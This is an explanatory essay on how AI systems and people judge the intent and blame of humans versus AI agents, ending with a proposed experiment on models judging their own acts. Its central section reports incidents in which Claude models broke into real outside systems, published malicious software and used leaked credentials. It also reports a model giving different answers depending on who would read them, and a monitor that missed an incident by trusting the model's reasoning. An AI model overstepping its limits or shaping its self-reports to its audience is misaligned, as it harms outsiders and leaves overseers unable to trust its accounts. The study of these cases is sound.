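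People do not always judge machines more harshly than humans. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that in most earlier research, people blamed AI systems more than other machines but less than humans. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people often blamed machine drivers about as much as human drivers in similar roles. Stuart and Kneer note that in trolley dilemmas, people tended to blame humans more for acting and artificial agents more for failing to act.

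How much people blame an agent may depend more on its role than on whether it is a human or an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the roles of a human and an AI system in a hacking case. When the hacker had moderate independence, people assigned it more blame than the other party, whether the hacker was the human or the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that whether people blame humans or machines more depends on the comparison. There is therefore no single human bias against machines for a model to copy or correct.

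Chu and colleagues point out that a harsher standard for machines could be reasonable, since we may expect more from advanced technology than from tired and distracted people. That would justify an assessor in applying a harsher standard to an AI agent than to a person, and perhaps in assigning it more blame, but not in reporting its aim or knowledge differently.

### Recklessness or intent in a real incident

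The most detailed published attempt to judge an AI agent's state of mind is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database.

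In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to have attacked real targets believing they were simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the targets were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

Its new verdict was that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, by pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. The verdict on Mythos 5 rests on several findings:

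- **It could recognise the evidence.** Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same information piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence only about 1% of the time.
- **Doubt didn't stop it.** In reruns with stronger signs that the target was real, the model was more likely to write that it might be real, but it acted much as before. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.
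- **It made no serious attempt to find out.** After reaching the internet, it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.
- **It stayed on task.** Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

These findings support recklessness better than a wish to harm outsiders. But Anthropic defines recklessness as a tendency in behaviour, whereas criminal law requires awareness of the risk. The evidence that the model was aware is mixed. When investigators reran the incident and interrupted it with a question, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers around the time it committed to its plan, but in almost none later on. The early answers show that the model could recognise the risk when asked, but not that it considered the risk unprompted. If it did not, its conduct was closer to negligence, and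 Anthropic also calls the model's assessment of its surroundings "negligent".

Also, not all of the damage was a side effect. Entering the database was a step towards solving the exercise, so the model intended to enter it by Ward and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, intention depends on what the agent believes about its situation, so whether the model intended to enter a *real company's* database depends on what it took the database to be. The dispute over what Mythos 5 believed therefore affects the verdicts on both intention and recklessness.

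The other incidents Anthropic examined closely involved different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but because the company shared a name with the fictional target, it assumed it had permission to attack. In reruns, hints that the attack was unauthorised made it much less likely to continue. An internal research model wrongly concluded it was in a copy of the whole internet and stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. An assessor that recorded only "broke into a real system" would miss these differences, and the mistakes call for different remedies.

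An assessment that starts from damage also can't show whether the assessor would judge good side effects the same way. Suppose an agent ignores the limits of its task and changes a stranger's server, and the change happens to close a security hole. The agent has been just as reckless as one whose change causes a breakdown, and may well cause a breakdown next time. A developer who wants to predict an agent's behaviour should record both cases. Anthropic's wider search partly did this by checking about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access rather than only for damage.

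Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged, so models already assess the conduct of closely related models. But Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. An AI assessor should treat an agent's statements about its beliefs as evidence to compare with what the agent did, as Anthropic eventually did.

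### When a model judges itself

A model that applied the human asymmetry to itself would tend to report that it caused harmful side effects intentionally. After the server restart, it might write, "I intentionally deleted your results." The other team could reasonably read this as sabotage, and the model's operators might investigate a hostile motive instead of fixing how the agent handles warnings. Frequent false reports of intentional harm would also make a true one harder to notice.

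A model that exempted itself would cause the opposite problem. It might write that it has no intentions and so cannot have deleted anything intentionally. Even if true, this omits what the operators most need to know, which is that the agent read the warning and went ahead with the deletion.

Safety training may push models towards exempting themselves from judgements about conduct. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared three small fine-tuned models from Meta and Google with versions in which they had suppressed the effects of safety training. On a scale from 0 to 10, the altered models rated their own agency 2.9 points higher and their own consciousness 2.1 higher. They also attributed more mind to chatbots in general, robots and animals, but only slightly more to humans.

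The alteration did not significantly affect performance on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and knowledge. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves and other non-humans without weakening their ability to reason about human minds. They found a matching pattern inside one of the models, Llama 3 8B. After fine-tuning, the internal direction associated with attributing minds to non-humans pointed further away from the direction associated with safety, while the angle between the safety direction and the one for reasoning about beliefs hardly changed.

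This is only indirect evidence about self-judgment. The models are small, and suppressing the effects of safety training isn't the same as never having had it. Kim and colleagues also asked general questions about agency, and a model that denies having agency could still answer "yes" when asked whether it deleted a file intentionally. But combined with the evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the asymmetry for human characters, the results give a reason to test whether the same training makes a model more likely to judge people's harmful acts intentional and less likely to judge its own that way.

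The closest experiment on models judging their own results is *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), in which pairs of players shared gains and losses. After each result, both players stated how much of it was their own doing. The study measured egocentric bias as the share of credit players claimed for gains minus the share of blame they accepted for losses. This bias was about 0.05 smaller in language-model agents than in people. However, the agents also used a narrower range of the answer scale, which alone could make their measured bias smaller. The players also judged their responsibility rather than their intentions, and a player can be largely responsible for a loss they were trying to avoid.

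The Mythos 5 incident shows that self-reports can also depend on the audience. When investigators asked the model whether its actions might be causing real harm, it acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted that harm was possible, they asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled down what it was doing only 7% of the time.

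A model's report on its own conduct should therefore rely on the record wherever possible. In the server case, the model could write: "The log contained a warning that a restart would delete the other team's results. I restarted the server to finish my job. The record contains no sign that I was trying to delete them, but my own account of my reasons may be unreliable." If the restart had rescued the frozen program, the report should describe the warning and the aim in the same way.

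### An experiment on self-judgment

No one seems to have published a direct test of whether models show the side-effect asymmetry when they judge their own acts. Such a test could pair a harmful or a helpful side effect with each of three actors: the model itself, another model and a person. In the server story, the log would contain a message that a restart will either delete another team's results or rescue that team's frozen program. The records would otherwise differ only in the name of whoever restarted the server.

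The simplest way to create the self condition is to tell the model that it restarted the server, but the model may treat this as fiction because it has no record of doing so. A more realistic way is to let the model do the job in a sealed test environment and then question it about what it did. However, a model that always avoids the harmful restart would produce no harmful acts to judge.

Researchers could combine the two by collecting real records of restarts from several models and changing only the label, so that the same record appears as the assessor's own work, another model's or a person's. If ratings change with the label, the assessor is responding to who supposedly acted. If they depend instead on who really wrote the record, the assessor may be recognising or favouring its own style of writing.

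An asymmetry score for each actor isn't enough, as these invented average intentionality ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 show.

| Pattern | Own act: harm / help | Another model's: harm / help | A person's: harm / help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
| Denying that any AI has intentions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 4 |
| Excusing itself | 4 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
| Confessing too much | 10 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
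| Flattering itself | 4 / 8 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 |

A model may deny that any AI has intentions, or it may excuse only itself. Either way, its asymmetry score for its own acts is zero, which could look like freedom from bias. These two kinds of model differ only in how they judge another model, so the study should report every average, not just the asymmetry scores. It should also include records in which the agent plainly wanted the side effect, because a model that rates even these at zero for itself isn't using the evidence.

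An assessor should ask separately what the actor knew, what it aimed to do, whether it broke a rule, and whether it deserves blame or credit, as in the itemised assessment of the chairman. When the records are identical, the answers about knowledge and aim shouldn't depend on whether the actor is a person or an AI agent. Answers about rules may reasonably differ if, for example, the company forbids AI agents but not engineers to restart shared servers. The record should also state that the actor read the whole log, because an assessor might otherwise assume that a model read every line and a person skimmed it.

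Researchers should vary who the model is told will read its answer, given how Mythos 5 responded to the private note. They should also have it judge another model from the same company and one from a competitor, since it may make the same excuses for closely related models as for itself. People should judge the same records so that researchers can see whether the model judges machines as people do.

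The study would also need many different stories. Suppose the asymmetry score for the model's own acts minus the score for a person's has a standard deviation of 2 points across stories. With 40 pairs of stories, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the 2-point difference in the table between confessing too much and applying one standard, but detecting a smaller difference would require more stories.
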